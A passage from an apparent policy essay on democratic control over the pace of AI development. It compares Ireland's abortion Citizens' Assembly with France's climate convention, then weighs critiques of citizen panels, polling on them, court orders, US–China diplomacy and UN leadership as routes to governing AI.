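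| Promise | Parliament required a committee to consider the report and the government to answer each recommendation | President Macron promised to pass on the proposals "without filter" |
| Result | Referendum in 2018, with 66.4% for removing the ban | 149 proposals, which the government adopted only in part |

In Ireland, 87% of the Citizens' Assembly's members voted against keeping the constitutional ban on abortion as it was. They also recommended allowing abortion in more circumstances than many politicians had expected. A parliamentary committee spent months considering their report, and in May 2018 voters removed the ban. Parliament passed a new abortion law that December.

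In France, President Macron immediately rejected three proposals, including a lower motorway speed limit and a tax on dividends. Ministers and parliament then weakened many of the others. A plan for a referendum on adding climate protection to the constitution failed because the two houses of parliament could not agree on the wording. When the members of the citizens' convention met again in early 2021, they rated the government's handling of their proposals 3.3 out of 10 on average.

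Macron's promise was bolder than the Irish parliament's but much less useful. His phrase "without filter" did not specify which proposals should become law, which should go to voters, or what would happen if ministers disagreed. The Irish resolution promised only an answer and a procedure, both of which the government could deliver.

The mandate does not explain the whole difference. Irish opinion had been moving for years towards allowing abortion, and changing one article of the constitution threatened no large industry. The French proposals affected airlines, farmers, drivers and builders. Rules on the pace of AI would resemble the French proposals in that they would cost powerful companies money.

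For AI, a legislature would do better to ask a few questions that it can act on, such as who should have the power to stop a release, and commit to voting on each answer by a fixed date. A general question about the future of AI would probably produce a list like the French one, from which ministers could pick what suited them.

### Panels and lasting publics

*AI and Democratic Publics*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, criticises the enthusiasm for assemblies more fundamentally. It argues that democracy depends on groups that last, such as parties, unions and social movements. These groups expect to face each other again, so they have reason to compromise and accept defeat. Strangers who meet for a few weekends lack the power and shared history to make an agreement hold.

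One of its examples is the American system for allocating donated kidneys. Doctors and scientists at first dominated the debate over a new algorithm, and patients and donor families had to win a place in it. The groups took ten years to reach a rough consensus, which most could accept even though not everyone was happy with it. The essay cites the French assemblies as a case where the alternative appears to have failed.

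The Irish case supports both sides of this dispute. The assembly found a position that politicians could adopt, but campaign groups had argued about abortion for decades, and a coalition of them campaigned in the referendum. The French members formed an association to defend their proposals, but it was new and had little power. An assembly on AI would probably need allies too. Some already exist, including unions, parents' groups and more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies who, according to Landemore and Tang, have called on Washington to back an international slowdown.

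But established groups also leave people out. No organisation represents teenagers who may one day become attached to a chatbot or workers in jobs that AI has not yet changed. A lottery can include such people before they have any reason to organise. The Knight essay accepts that occasional deliberation can supplement ordinary politics, which is how Ireland used it.

One Project, which wants citizen panels to help set AI rules, reports that 66% of Americans supported the idea in a survey by Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that works mainly with Democrats. Support held up among Trump voters, Biden voters and swing voters. One Project does not say who commissioned the survey. The survey asked about panels that "help to set" rules, which could mean anything from writing a letter to casting a binding vote, so the result does not show whether respondents would let a panel overrule Congress.

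### Courts and treaties

A court could limit the pace of AI by ordering a company to stop work. The order would bind the company immediately, which no citizens' assembly could do by itself. But the pace of AI would then depend on a judge, who would hear mainly from the two sides' lawyers.

Governments can also negotiate directly, as the United States and China did in agreeing on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomes the hotline but wants to keep American export controls on chips. A hotline offers a little assurance because each side can ask about a suspicious event before assuming the worst. The White House has also published an accord on superintelligence that, according to Amodei, encourages companies to allow embedded evaluators.

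The UN is choosing a successor to Secretary-General António Guterres. In *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) consider the choice critical for AI governance. Guterres has repeatedly said that AI must remain under human control. A new secretary-general could give the Citizens' Track a formal place in the Global Dialogue, but could not make the US or Chinese government follow the track's advice.

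Diplomats could agree on the pace of AI without consulting anyone outside government. If the danger were immediate, that would be better than waiting for a global assembly. But an agreement that limited a valuable technology for years would have to survive changes of government in the democracies that signed it. Negotiators could begin with a short-term agreement on inspections and ask national assemblies to review its limits before renewing it.
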